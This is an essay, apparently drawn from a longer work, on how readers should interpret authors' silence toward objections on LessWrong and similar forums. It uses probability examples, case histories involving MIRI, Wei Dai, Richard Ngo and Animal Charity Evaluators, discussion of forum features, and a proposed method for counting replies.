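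If all three probabilities are 0.9, their product is 0.73, and silence should raise a 50% belief that the event never happened to 79%. If all three are 0.67, the product is 0.30, and the same belief should stay below 60%. An argument from silence can therefore be weak even when each step is more likely than not.

The same test applies to whether Ruth has a good answer to Karl. Suppose that if she has one, there is an 80% chance that she would notice his comment, a 40% chance that she would then write her answer up, and a 70% chance that the reader would find it. The reader would then have only a 22% chance of seeing her answer. A reader who initially thought it 50% likely that she had no good answer should raise that to 56% after finding none. Even if she has none, Karl's objection may still fail for a reason that neither of them has thought of.

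Milstead applies the test to an argument by the Victorian writer Walter Cassels. Cassels inferred that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius doesn't report any mention of them in Papias's now-lost work. The argument relies on the silence of both Papias and Eusebius, so it needs six probabilities. A 50% belief in Cassels's conclusion rises to 79% if each probability is 0.95, but only to about 51% if each is 0.6.

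Forum readers make a similar inference when a critic's reply post doesn't mention a response from the original author and they assume there was none. The author may have responded without the critic noticing, or the critic may have noticed but not updated the post. Unlike Cassels, who could not check what Papias wrote, forum readers can check the original thread in a minute.

### Looking for patterns

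A reader who knows an author's habits can interpret a particular silence much better. The commenter who doubted Temple's complaint about evasive exits suggested looking for users who habitually make them. He thought the same pattern among users in general would be evidence that evasion is a common reason for silence on the site. The method depends, though, on a community that keeps track of reputations.

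To test Ines this way, a reader could collect old objections to her posts that other people have since settled, then compare how often she answered the sound ones and the unsound ones. Even a short record can be informative. Suppose she had answered one of five sound objections and all five unsound ones. This record is about 36 times as probable for an author with the habits described above as for one who answers 60% of objections regardless of quality.

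The difficult part is deciding which objections were sound. If the reader lets Ines's silence influence that decision, the test will confirm whatever the reader already suspected, so ideally somebody should judge the objections without knowing which ones she answered. Counting the threads in which a critic had the last word doesn't help either, because every discussion ends with somebody's comment, and persistent critics will have the last word more often.

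Readers may also learn more about the critic from a pattern of silence. The commenter who suggested the test found his exchange with Temple useless and unusually tiring, and eventually told Temple he didn't blame people who had stopped replying to him. If many authors who normally answer comments stop answering the same person, the most likely explanation is something about that person's comments, which could be their tone or length as easily as their quality. A reader should therefore check how an author treats other critics before inferring much from her silence toward one.

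### When an organization explains but doesn't answer

In 2021 an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors, of damaging open discussion. One complaint was that ACE had withdrawn from a conference because of a planned speaker's comments about race. ACE called the post hostile and declined to discuss it further, and commenters argued about how to interpret that response.

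One of them recommended that readers keep their previous best guess when an organization chooses not to respond. He feared that thinking worse of it would push every dispute into public, even when that made the discussion worse, and make it harder to keep information private. Another called ACE's refusal to respond "actual, boring, normal, bayesian evidence" that it had no good response. He didn't think the evidence was overwhelming, but he thought ACE probably didn't have a short, convincing reply, because it could easily have posted one.

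The first commenter answered that people don't always have to update on all their evidence, and that committing in advance to ignore some of it can be valuable. The second agreed that there is some value in letting everyone refuse to comment without suspicion, because if only people with something to hide refuse, a refusal gives them away. He would therefore act on a refusal a little less, but he would still treat it as evidence.

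A third commenter asked whether the policy obeyed conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a reader's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The policy breaks this rule in the case of Ines, who answers 66 of her 100 objections. For those 66, the reader's estimate should fall from 40% to 18% on average. If it stays at 40% for the other 34, the overall average is about 26%, although 40 of the objections are sound. A reader who counts replies in authors' favor but never counts silence against them will be biased toward authors. The policy is consistent only if an author's decision to reply has nothing to do with whether the objection is sound.

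The first commenter didn't answer that question and instead explained his motivation with a game between two organizations. Each gets 2 points if both discuss their differences privately, and 1 if both argue in public. If only one goes public, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each is therefore tempted to go public, and he thought that penalizing silence made the temptation stronger. The third commenter replied that the game left out the audience, which can learn a lot from a public argument, and that ACE had shown no sign of wanting to discuss the matter privately with its critics.

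The game is a reason to be careful about penalties that an organization can see and respond to, such as downvotes, but it isn't a good reason for a reader to misjudge how likely a criticism is to be correct. For ACE, though, a reader's judgment is hard to separate from a penalty, because donors who privately lose confidence in its recommendations may stop following them.

The third commenter also asked whether a reasonable explanation for not answering should count in an organization's favor. He suggested a norm that organizations should at least give such an explanation, and that readers may hold silence or an unreasonable explanation against them. The first commenter neither accepted nor rejected this. He said his views were too complicated to convey in writing without a lot of effort and offered to talk offline. The third commenter thought that would take hours and convince at most one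 person.

An author's stated reasons for not replying should count only if they change the likelihood ratio, and some change it against the author. Suppose again that there was a 50% chance that Ines had missed Karl's comment, which put the reader at 51% that she had no answer. If she now writes that she has read it but is too busy to reply, the reader knows she didn't miss it. An author with no answer could say the same thing just as easily, so the reader should move to about 82%, even though her message was more considerate to Karl than silence.

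If she has a reason that would have kept her quiet whether or not Karl was right, and readers can check it, the ratio returns to 1 and the reader goes back to 40%. Young and colleagues make the same exception. They expect "no comment" to work like silence in many cases, but not when something like ongoing legal proceedings keeps a person from speaking.

An author's reason for not answering also has to apply to the question that was asked. In the ACE discussion, a board member, speaking for himself, denied that the organization had meant to cancel the speaker. Somebody asked what compromise ACE had been seeking when it contacted the conference organizers. The board member replied that ACE keeps its correspondence with other groups confidential. The questioner pointed out that nobody needed to see the messages to learn what sort of compromise ACE had wanted. Confidentiality was a good reason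 to withhold the organizers' side of the correspondence, but a much weaker reason for ACE not to describe its own request.

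## The reasons authors give for not replying

In 2013 Wei Dai asked the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organization Yudkowsky had co-founded, why they so often ignored his criticisms, and several people answered. MIRI hoped that a small team would one day build a "Friendly AI", a machine far more capable than people that would still serve human values.

### Dai's question to MIRI

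Carl Shulman, a researcher close to MIRI, had argued that a small team could adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to August 28, 2013, Dai doubted that any team could meet such a standard. A design would rest on many philosophical assumptions, and the finished AI might make some of them permanent. Philosophers have almost never settled a significant problem to one another's satisfaction. Dai was taking the "outside view", which means predicting how an attempt will go from similar past attempts, and he used Yudkowsky's own criteria for when to take it. The objection was substantive because the plan depended on the team knowing whether its design was safe.

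Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher affiliated with MIRI, replied at length. But Dai hadn't written the post for Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about much of this. Dai then wondered in a comment why MIRI people often didn't respond to his criticisms of their strategy. He was thinking of raising them in person at an upcoming workshop and asked readers what else he could try.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that explaining strategic choices and replying to criticisms took enormous amounts of time. His example was *Superintelligence*, the book that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing to set out perhaps a tenth of what insiders considered the basics of AI risk. The book would take Bostrom about two and a half years in all, plus hundreds of hours of other people's help, and Muehlhauser thought anyone else would have needed longer.

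Dai called this a "generic excuse", though not a bad one for ignoring people who knew little about the subject. But his own posts shared most of MIRI's assumptions, and each dealt with only one or two disagreements. If those weren't worth answering, he couldn't see whose criticisms would be. He had a point about the book, since Bostrom had to explain the whole subject to newcomers, whereas a reply to Dai could have skipped nearly all of it.

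Another commenter had read the post and kept quiet for a different reason. This person, who referred to MIRI as "them" and so may not have been on its staff, agreed that Dai had found a problem but didn't see how discussing it would help yet. The commenter thought MIRI would have to try several strategies, such as interesting academic mathematicians in its research, and see which looked promising. Dai replied that he had understood the work with mathematicians as preparation for the small team, and that it could succeed completely without solving his problem. He also thought waiting was risky, because MIRI's research might lead somebody to build a dangerous AI sooner.

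Here a reader largely agreed with the objection but had stayed silent, so other readers couldn't tell. One sentence posted earlier would have shown them that at least one person sympathetic to MIRI thought Dai was right about the difficulty.

A third commenter was surprised that Dai was even wondering, since MIRI and its predecessor had responded to only about two criticisms of their strategy in their whole history. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did get answers. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell wasn't recommending MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to donors. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both posted replies by September 2012. Since those replies also took time, "no time" seems to have meant that Dai's objections had lower priority than a public verdict that could affect donations.

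### What happened once he asked

Yudkowsky soon joined the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* and asked whether Dai agreed that hard philosophical problems have answers that fit on a page once people clear up their confusions. Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find. He was more worried that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong while believing he had them right. He said he had written several posts explaining why he didn't accept Yudkowsky's claim to have solved metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are.

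Yudkowsky saw little reason to worry about philosophers' failure to agree on free will, because they approached problems so differently from him. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had solved free will the same way he had. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky would become less confident if Drescher disagreed with several of his ideas, but nobody in the thread answered.

Dai had already said that he was satisfied with MIRI's engagement, assuming Yudkowsky didn't abruptly disappear as he sometimes had before. Yudkowsky may have answered the question about Drescher in person, since Dai was about to visit. Dai himself told Christiano that he was busy that day and would respond to the rest of a comment later or when they met. Someone later asked whether they had discussed it at the workshop and whether Dai would share the outcome, but nobody replied to that comment.

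Muehlhauser had asked which other discussions Dai most wanted MIRI to join. Dai named two of his older posts, and Muehlhauser wrote initial replies to both. One of these evidently appeared under *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, which Dai had published on May 16, 2012. The two were discussing it there by September 2, 2013. Muehlhauser replied more than fifteen months after Dai published that post, but within five days of Dai's newer one.

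Muehlhauser replied that he had nothing "special or insightful to say" and hoped that things would become clearer as the situation developed. He listed some suggestions from other readers that he found reasonable, and asked whether the question affected what MIRI should do now. Dai thought it did, because every suggestion, such as having separate teams check each other's work, would multiply the cost of a safe project and put it further behind careless ones.

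Muehlhauser said Dai's objection changed little for him, because he had always expected Friendly AI to need enormous resources and doubted that a nonprofit would build it first. He wondered whether Dai had again written for Yudkowsky and received a response from someone with different views. This is a better reason for silence than lack of time, because someone who never shared Yudkowsky's plan doesn't need to answer an objection to it. The reason is weaker for Muehlhauser, an executive director whose organization was still following the plan.

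### Answers that nobody had written down

Later in the conversation, Muehlhauser explained that he believed Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of Dai's ideas. At MIRI's strategy meetings, he said, people quickly reached arguments that some of them had known for more than five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down.

Muehlhauser explained that there was a great deal to write and that other projects often seemed more valuable. Some people also hesitated to publish half-finished reasoning under their own names. He had tried paying others to interview Yudkowsky and Shulman and write up their notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing, and he was busy running MIRI. He added that Yudkowsky might do more good that summer by continuing his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It had become the most common answer when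 Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

Dai thought it was crazy that so few people held these arguments in their heads. He found it fairly easy to write up his own strategic thoughts, and he argued that unwritten thoughts weren't a good guide even for MIRI, because no outsider could check them.

"We've already thought of that" is hard for a reader to assess. It implies that an answer exists, but insiders could say the same thing if they had considered the objection and found no answer, or had considered a weaker version of it. Dai's objection remains unanswered until somebody writes the answer down.

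Muehlhauser then tried an approach that took less effort, announcing that he would post some "quick and dirty" thoughts on the strategic question of how efforts to make people more intelligent bear on Friendly AI. He later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, although another user had found the post useful.

### A dozen rounds of clarification

In 2020 Dai had a similar conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, under Ngo's post "AGIs as populations". Dai wanted Ngo to engage with arguments in Dai's own posts. He said he was too lazy and easily distracted to write long papers answering every possible counterargument. He proposed that Ngo tell him which points he found unconvincing, so that Dai could revise the posts to answer objections people really had.

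Ngo was skeptical because he expected arguments that Dai hadn't explained thoroughly to contain hidden mistakes, not because he already disagreed with them. He thought this was especially likely when they relied on new concepts such as "metaphilosophy", the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He expected Dai to answer an objection by saying that he had never made the claim Ngo was attacking, that he had assumed the opposite all along, or that the objection made no sense within his framework, and he expected them to repeat this a dozen times or more. Ngo had recently been through the same process with another researcher, Rohin, whose views were much closer to his own, and even getting near agreement had taken a huge amount of time.

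Ngo also doubted that Dai's revised posts would be worth having. He compared patching an argument to patching an AI until it is safe. A developer who corrects each bad behavior as it appears fixes only the ones that appear, and Dai's revisions would likewise fix only the problems Ngo could spot. Ngo wanted Dai to develop the ideas properly first, ideally in a series of posts or a paper. One of Dai's posts listed about thirty items, which made it hard to know where to start and led Ngo to suspect that their average quality was low.

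But Ngo agreed to try one, and when Dai suggested three short posts, he responded to all three. The first argued that advanced AI would greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo doubted that the savings would matter much compared with differences in intelligence between AIs, and noted that people would hesitate to give one AI all their resources without knowing it was safe. The post on metaphilosophy puzzled him more, because its description of philosophy seemed to fit any kind of thinking, including choosing a chess move. He couldn't tell whether Dai had a deep idea or was using the word nonsensically.

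The third post warned that even well-behaved AIs might corrupt human values, for example by giving people power faster than their morals could develop. Ngo asked what that would look like. After another user tried to explain, Ngo said he still didn't know whether Dai meant that the wrong people would be in charge or that anyone in charge would go wrong. As he had more or less predicted, they were still working out what the claim was after two comments.

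His prediction was about reaching agreement, though, and Dai had asked for something that took less work. Ngo had told him in several hundred words which of the three arguments he could follow and where he got lost in the others. That first round was useful on its own, even if a full discussion might well have taken a dozen.

### Counting the hours

If Habryka's guess of a factor of five in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* is right, a handful of short criticisms can create days of work for an author.

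Suppose ten readers each spend 20 minutes on a critical comment under Ruth's post about her lie detector. At Habryka's five-to-one ratio, Ruth needs nearly 17 hours to answer them all. If each reader then posts a 20-minute follow-up, the total rises to more than 33 hours. Each critic has made a reasonable request, but can't see how much time Ruth needs to answer everyone.

Even if the ratio were only two, the first ten comments would still take Ruth nearly seven hours. She can save time by answering once when several people raise the same objection, but ten critics may disagree with her for ten different reasons. Dai told Christiano that he found it hard to argue with several people at once because he adopts most of an opponent's assumptions and has to switch to a different set for each person.

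Individual cases also vary widely around the average. If Karl took five minutes to ask whether the detector works on unprompted lies, and Ruth needs a 40-hour week to find out, answering takes 480 times as long as asking.

Habryka thinks the critic's position is easier in other ways too. A critic needn't make any positive claim, and can take credit for drawing out the explanation if the author answers well or for exposing a bad idea if the author answers badly. He sees no problem with this where people trust each other. But he thinks a hostile critic could overwhelm almost any author, however good their writing, and compares such a critic to someone who knocks out a website by flooding it with requests.

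A reply can also lose the author votes. Habryka writes that once a thread is about three replies deep, almost the only people voting are moderators and a few very active users. He says that if the moderators didn't vote in threads with Achmiz, the author's replies reliably lost points while Achmiz's gained them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone explaining a decision to fund fewer areas declined to discuss specific choices, worried that any further detail would give critics more to attack.

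Davis argues in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* that the ratio of effort between asking and answering is logically irrelevant. He accepts that asking is easier, since checking an idea usually takes less work than producing one, but he doesn't see whom this harms. In his view, an honest author should be glad to learn of a flaw, and readers can downvote questions that aren't worth answering, so a persistent critic is checking the author's work for free. He adds that even authors who care only about status have a reason to reply, because thorough answers often get high karma and probing questions rarely do.

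This is a good argument against silencing critics, which Davis was opposing, but it does less to explain what an author with ten comments waiting should do. Ruth could be grateful for all of them and still not have 17 hours to answer them. The karma she earns also depends on readers seeing her answers, and few will if Habryka is right about who votes deep in a thread. Neither Davis nor Habryka offers timings or vote counts to settle the matter.

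Davis shows that criticism sometimes takes substantial effort. One of Habryka's examples is a 2018 thread in which an author, Benjamin Hoffman, gave up in frustration after Achmiz had, in Habryka's view, refused to do much of the thinking. Davis found that Achmiz had written a 750-word comment in the same thread, which Habryka had called great at the time and suggested turning into a post.

Habryka had spent about a hundred hours in most years trying to change how Achmiz commented. In the ban announcement, he wrote that people affected by such decisions should be able to defend themselves on the site, but that he would have to limit the time he spent answering them.

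### How far to believe the reasons

The reasons are easier to judge when sorted by what a reader could check.

| Reason for not replying | Who gave it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer takes too long | Muehlhauser, Habryka | Whether the author wrote long replies to others at the time |
| Other work matters more | Muehlhauser | What the author produced instead |
| Talking won't settle it yet | The commenter who agreed with Dai | Whether later events could settle it, and what waiting costs |
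| The argument is too unclear | Ngo | Whether other readers understood it |
| A reply would bring downvotes or attacks | The person funding fewer areas | What happened to earlier replies |
| The objection is to someone else's view | Muehlhauser | What the author or organization has claimed |
| Insiders have already considered it | Muehlhauser | Nothing, until somebody writes the answer down |

Davis mentions some simpler possibilities, including that the author missed the notification or died.

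As with "I'm busy", authors who had no answer could honestly give most of these reasons. No author in these exchanges admits to keeping quiet because they read an objection and found no answer. Muehlhauser's "nothing special or insightful" comes closest, but he was responding to a post that asked for ideas, so he could admit to having none without giving up a claim.

Authors have good reason to prefer respectable explanations. After Dai said, with unusual candor, that he was too lazy to write long papers, someone took one of his comments in that conversation from five points to zero with a single vote. Dai asked why, and Ngo, who hadn't cast the vote, guessed that the voter had seen one person asking for more rigor and the other saying he was too lazy to provide it. If Ngo was right, other authors with unflattering reasons have cause to keep them private.

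What authors do after someone complains is better evidence. Muehlhauser cited a book that had taken years, then within days wrote long comments about strategy and replied to two old posts. He may have been right that he couldn't give a complete answer, but he could have given a partial one, and Dai seems to have been content with partial answers. Muehlhauser's main obstacle was probably that he had a full explanation in mind when a paragraph would have helped.

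Secondhand accounts need more caution. In June 2025 Achmiz asked for examples of useful authors whom he had discouraged from using the site. Habryka named several, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, and said there were dozens more. When Davis asked Alexander, Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka recalled conversations with both men, and Alexander later said that he didn't remember but basically trusted Habryka. Other authors did complain directly, including Duncan Sabien, who said in 2023 that he had withheld a post from LessWrong because of Achmiz.

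## Old posts, departed authors and what the forum's records show

Muehlhauser and Ngo explained why they hadn't replied to arguments they knew about, but an author may never see an objection that arrives late. For example, Karl might find Ruth's post about her lie detector three years after she published it, and only then post his objection.

### A comment on a three-year-old post

Karl's comment won't bring the post back to the top of the front page. LessWrong ranks its latest posts using only their karma and age, so a new comment makes no difference. The formula, borrowed from the technology news site Hacker News, moves posts up for karma and down for age. Under a simplified version that divides karma by age in days, a 1,000-day-old post with 300 karma would rank below a day-old post with a single point.

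Old posts can also reach the front page through recommendations. In *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the LessWrong team announced that a recommendation engine would choose half the posts on the default list. The team made the engine take half of its picks from posts more than a year old, because the older ranking pushed people to discuss only the latest material. Ruth's post might therefore find new readers, but probably not because of Karl's objection, since a team member noted that active discussion didn't seem to be much of a factor in the recommendations. The engine also counts a post as read once somebody scrolls to the comments, whether or not they read Karl's objection.

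For years the front page also had a Recent Discussion section, which showed the newest comments on posts of any age, so a late objection could briefly be seen there. In 2024 the site received between 1,000 and 2,000 comments a week, according to a reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*. At 1,500 a week, the latest 50 comments would have covered less than six hours.

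In May 2025 Ruben Bloom, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Ruby, announced a replacement in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*. The new feed mixes recent comments with recommended material, some of it years old. A user complained in *How do you read Less Wrong?* that they could no longer scroll back through all the recent comments until they reached ones they recognized. When somebody asked how to get a plain chronological list back, the suggestion was to follow everyone whose writing they wanted to see. Following people wouldn't help a reader find Karl if they had never heard of him. A reader who knew about the option could still sort the site's archive by recent comments.

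The feed sometimes revives old disagreements too. It showed one user a batch of five-year-old posts, which led to discussions about curi, the user who in 2020 had proposed a rule for ending debates.

Ruth herself should get a notification under the bell icon on the site, but she won't see it there if she no longer visits. In *LessWrong email subscriptions?*, the team considered offering more notifications by email, including for replies, to people who don't visit regularly. One user there thought alerts about new posts on a topic appeared only on the site unless people switched them to email. If the same is true of replies and Ruth never changed the setting, she may not learn about Karl's comment for years, if ever.

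Other readers could draw attention to the comment by voting for it, but the team has found that people seem to vote much less on older posts. One user pointed out under the LessWrong FAQ that sorting comments by score makes this worse. Early comments collect votes while the post is busy, stay at the top because of those votes, and so collect more. The user suggested ranking each comment by how often people who could have seen it voted for it:

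> score = (upvotes + a) / (page views since the comment appeared + b)

Here a/b is the average number of upvotes per view, and including it in the score stops a comment with one view and one vote from going straight to the top. Suppose comments average one upvote per 50 views, so a is 1 and b is 50. An early comment with 30 upvotes from 2,000 views would score 31/2,050, or about 0.015. If Karl's comment had 4 upvotes from 100 views, it would score 5/150, or about 0.033, and readers would see it first. One team member promised to raise the idea again, and someone else thought the team had already made the change.

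The oldest posts date from before the site had threaded replies, so the site shows their comments oldest first to keep the conversations readable. A reader who liked getting recommendations for 17-year-old posts complained that this put the most useful comments, about what people had learned since, at the bottom. Someone suggested a separate section at the top for comments written more than a year after the post, and the team was interested.

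### Late comments are welcome

Etiquette doesn't stop people from objecting to old posts. One new member's first comment was on a four-year-old post by Wei Dai, which the member had assumed was new because the site displayed it at the top of the page. The member asked whether there was a rule against replying to posts past a certain age. Everyone who answered was encouraging, and one person said they loved getting such comments, because writing seemed less worthwhile if readers soon forgot it. But someone who was very confident that no such rule existed warned that few people would see, vote on or respond to a late comment.

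Another user, who was working through AI safety posts that were one to three years old, got much the same advice. Comments on topics of lasting interest would improve the posts for later readers, while comments on passing controversies would do no harm but might get no answer.

By one account, most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. People evidently keep reading posts long after voting and discussion have stopped. A developer who finds Ruth's post in its fourth year will see the karma it earned in its first week, and may have to scroll past several dozen comments to find Karl's.

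### Why conversations fizzle out

Even an objection to a new post has to arrive quickly. In *Why don't long running conversations happen on LessWrong?*, the user adamzerner imagines studying a post's subject for a long time before commenting. He expects he would get a reply or two, and perhaps a few days of discussion, before everyone moved on to whatever was on the front page. If he is right, the critics who prepare most carefully are the least likely to get an answer. Karl could ask about unprompted lies within an hour of reading the post. If he first spent a month rerunning Ruth's experiment, his objection would be much stronger, but fewer people would still be around to discuss it.

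He suggested that users could commit in advance to a month of discussion, perhaps with karma or money at stake, or that the front page could keep a few posts in place for that long. As an experiment, he pledged to respond to every comment on his own post for a month. He later added that he would skip comments that didn't seem worth a response, though anyone could ask him to respond to a particular one. This is less generous than the original pledge, but it makes his silence easier to interpret, because someone he ignored that month could reasonably guess that he had read the comment and thought little of it.

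Several replies blame the software. Old-fashioned bulletin boards move a thread to the top whenever anyone replies, so conversations there can last for years, though one commenter recalled that people often repeat the same points until a moderator closes the thread. Others described their own experiences. One person stops commenting when convenient, for fear of a reputation for always wanting the last word. Another had often put a fair bit of time into comments that authors had explicitly asked for, only to have them ignored, and now worries at every stage of a discussion that it will happen again. A third remembered a debate in which the other person stopped responding, and never found out whether he had given up, forgotten about it or been banned.

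A moderator guessed that each further level of replies loses about half the readers. Karl's second objection, that Ruth's fifty wordings all mean the same thing, is a reply to her reply, so it is two levels below his first. If 400 people read the first, about 100 would read the second, though it is just as damaging.

The moderator advised continuing a long discussion in a new post. A new post gives the objection its own place on the front page, and the site can list that post under the original as a "pingback", an automatic link to a later post that cites it. Bringing up an old objection in a new discussion can also work, as it did when Dai pointed Muehlhauser to his 2012 post.

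### Posts that nobody criticizes

Some research posts get no comments. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, mentioned on a weekly call that she wanted feedback on a post about "infra-Bayesian physicalism". She had published it with a user called Diffractor more than five weeks earlier, and nobody had commented. The post proposed a formal answer to the problem, open for years, of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

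Another participant in the call wondered how many other posts this had happened to, and published *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*. The author searched about 200 Alignment Forum posts for original research that was more than two weeks old and had at least 20 karma, but had no comments or pingbacks there except from its own authors. Some of these posts may have had comments on LessWrong, and the author expected that some were too straightforward to need any. But the author thought it was worth the small effort to bring a post up again if there was even a 10% chance that it had been forgotten and its writer was stuck without feedback.

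One reader explained how this happens. They had seen Kosoy's post and wanted to look into it, but the mathematical notation was dense and unfamiliar, so they put it off until they forgot. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise. They thought a comment summarizing the main idea would have helped them get started.

This reader proposed a "needs feedback" flag that would periodically return a post to the front page until it received comments. Someone else pointed out that authors would forget to remove the flag or would put it on everything, and suggested limiting each author to two or three flagged posts. Commenters could earn double karma for responding to flagged posts, with the extra coming from the post author's karma. People also discussed whether a hasty comment is better than none. The list's author thought it usually was, since a point that seems obvious to the commenter may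 be new to the researcher.

One reader said the list had prompted them to read and comment on a post about how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a set of agents. The list's author hoped that someone would publish similar lists periodically but didn't arrange for anyone to do so. A more ambitious project, in which three researchers wrote in-depth reviews of selected posts, had already stalled. One of the three told a commenter that it was "dead at the moment" because none of them had enough time for it.

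A lack of objections can therefore be as hard to interpret as a lack of answers. If Ruth's post has one unanswered objection and a rival post about lie detectors has none, the only reason may be that nobody has worked through the rival post's mathematics. The rival post's 20 karma shows that people liked it, but they could have voted without checking the argument.

### Authors who have left

By the time somebody objects to an old post, its author may have stopped using the forum. In 2025 an anonymous user listed eleven prominent authors who had left or become less active, in a comment on *sunwillrise's Shortform*, the user's own page of short posts. The list included Muehlhauser, Dai and Ngo, from the exchanges about MIRI and "AGIs as populations".

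The list should be read with care. It originally said that a writer called lsusr had officially said goodbye, but another user pointed out that the goodbye was an April Fool's joke and that lsusr was still taking part. The list's author then corrected the error. Dai hadn't published a post for over a year, but he was still having productive discussions in the comments, so he could have answered an objection. Muehlhauser had more clearly left. According to the list, he hadn't been seriously active for seven years, and Said Achmiz added that most links to his old personal website no longer worked. Someone who now objects to what Muehlhauser told Dai in 2013 shouldn't expect a reply.

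sunwillrise agreed with Achmiz about most of the faults he found in other people's posts but suspected that, taken together, his comments had helped to drive good writers away. The essayist gwern, who was on the list, replied that Achmiz had nothing to do with his own case, except that Achmiz had helped build gwern's personal website and so made it more attractive to write there. He had more ideas for essays than he could use, and he got less out of arguing than when he was starting out. He thought it would be strange if authors who had been prominent in 2015 were still writing as much on LessWrong ten years later. Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, made a similar point, that any explanation should first be compared with the fact that most people don't keep up blogging for ten years.

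Pace's explanation seems enough to explain most of the list, and nobody in the thread showed that these authors had left at an unusual rate. But gwern's account suggests that authors may keep writing long after they lose interest in arguing. An author who answered nearly every comment in 2012 may answer hardly any in 2025, so it makes sense to judge a silence by the author's habits at the time of the objection.

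If Ruth had left before Karl commented, she would not have answered his objection whether or not it was sound, so readers can infer nothing from her silence. Readers can easily check whether she had left, because a user's page shows their posts and comments with dates. The check is less conclusive if Ruth's last comment came a day after Karl's, because she may have left partly because she didn't want to answer him.

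### What the activity figures show

In 2018 Achmiz published graphs of LessWrong's activity since it began, including posts per month, comments per post, and the authors whose posts had drawn the most discussion. One reader thought they showed steady posting but a slow decline in comments per post. A member of the site's team replied that since its recent relaunch the median number of comments per post had gone up a bit, while the average had probably stayed about the same. A longtime user remembered writing a program to keep up with hundreds of comments a day. This user found it strange that posts on AI alignment got so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory, since many more people must now be working on alignment.

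Bloom (2019), in *Data analysis of LW*, separated new users from old ones and found that new users were commenting less than new users had in the past, although they were voting more, viewing more pages and posting about as much. According to the 2024 figures, about 44,000 people visited the site in a typical week, 4,000 of them logged in, and about 400, fewer than one visitor in a hundred, wrote a comment.

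Fewer comments per post could mean fewer objections or only fewer thanks, and fifty of a post's sixty comments may come from an argument between two users. None of these figures distinguishes objections from compliments or shows whether the author replied. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often LessWrong authors answer objections, although researchers have made such counts for medical journals.

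A 2026 dataset called *lesswrong 260509* contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, an average of about 20 per post. For each comment, it records the author, the time, the score and which comment it replies to. A short program could use this to count the comments that received a direct reply from the post's author. But it would treat a reply to a side point as an answer, and it would miss answers in later posts.

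### How to count the answers

A proper count would need people to read the comments. They could draw posts at random from every year and karma level until they had 400 with at least one substantive objection each, then pick one objection at random from each post. Several objections from the same post would add less information than the same number from different posts, because whether they got replies would depend on one author's habits. With 400 objections, the estimated reply rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

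Two people should decide independently which comments are substantive objections, with the author's replies hidden so that a long answer doesn't make a comment look more important. They should also report how much they agree beyond what chance would produce. If they read 200 comments and each marks 40 as objections, with 30 in common, they agree on 180 comments (30 objections and 150 others), or 90%. But two people who each marked 40 comments at random would agree on 68% on average. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives (90 − 68)/(100 − 68), or about 0.69, a decent result but less impressive than 90%.

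For each objection, they would record whether the author answered it on the merits, replied only to a side point, explained why they weren't answering, or wrote nothing. They should check the author's later posts and any notes added to the original, and record the date of any answer. They should also allow every objection the same amount of time to be answered. If 30 in 100 get an answer within a week and another 10 within a year, a study that included objections from the previous week would report a rate below 40%, and the more of them it included, the lower the rate would be.

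The date of each author's last activity also matters. Suppose authors answered 160 of the 400 objections, or 40%, but 100 of the objections appeared after the author had left and went unanswered. Authors who were still active then answered 160 of 300, or 53%. Critics can use the 40% rate to estimate their chance of getting an answer on a random post, but the 53% rate is more useful for judging the silence of an author who is still active.

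The dataset excludes unlisted posts and shortform posts such as sunwillrise's, and it can't include private emails or unpublished comments.

A single reply rate also wouldn't show how suspicious to be when an author doesn't answer an objection. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the reply rates for sound and unsound objections, as in the test of Ines's habits, but across many authors.

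## Case histories of delayed, brief and missing answers

Until somebody does such a count, the best evidence about what happens to objections is the record of particular disputes. Most of the well-documented ones involve Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. They have many critics, and readers notice when they don't reply.

### Three and a half years over takeoff speeds

Yudkowsky has long expected a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from having little effect on the world to overpowering everyone in a very short time. On February 24, 2018, Paul Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds", an essay against this view. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published a similar critique by Katja Grace at about the same time.

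Christiano's alternative is slow only by comparison. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% today. He argued that a slightly weaker AI will come before any incredibly powerful one, because people find it easier to build a worse version of something, and that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims hold, the world will already be changing wildly when the most powerful systems arrive, and safety researchers should plan for that world rather than one that looks like 2018 until just before then.

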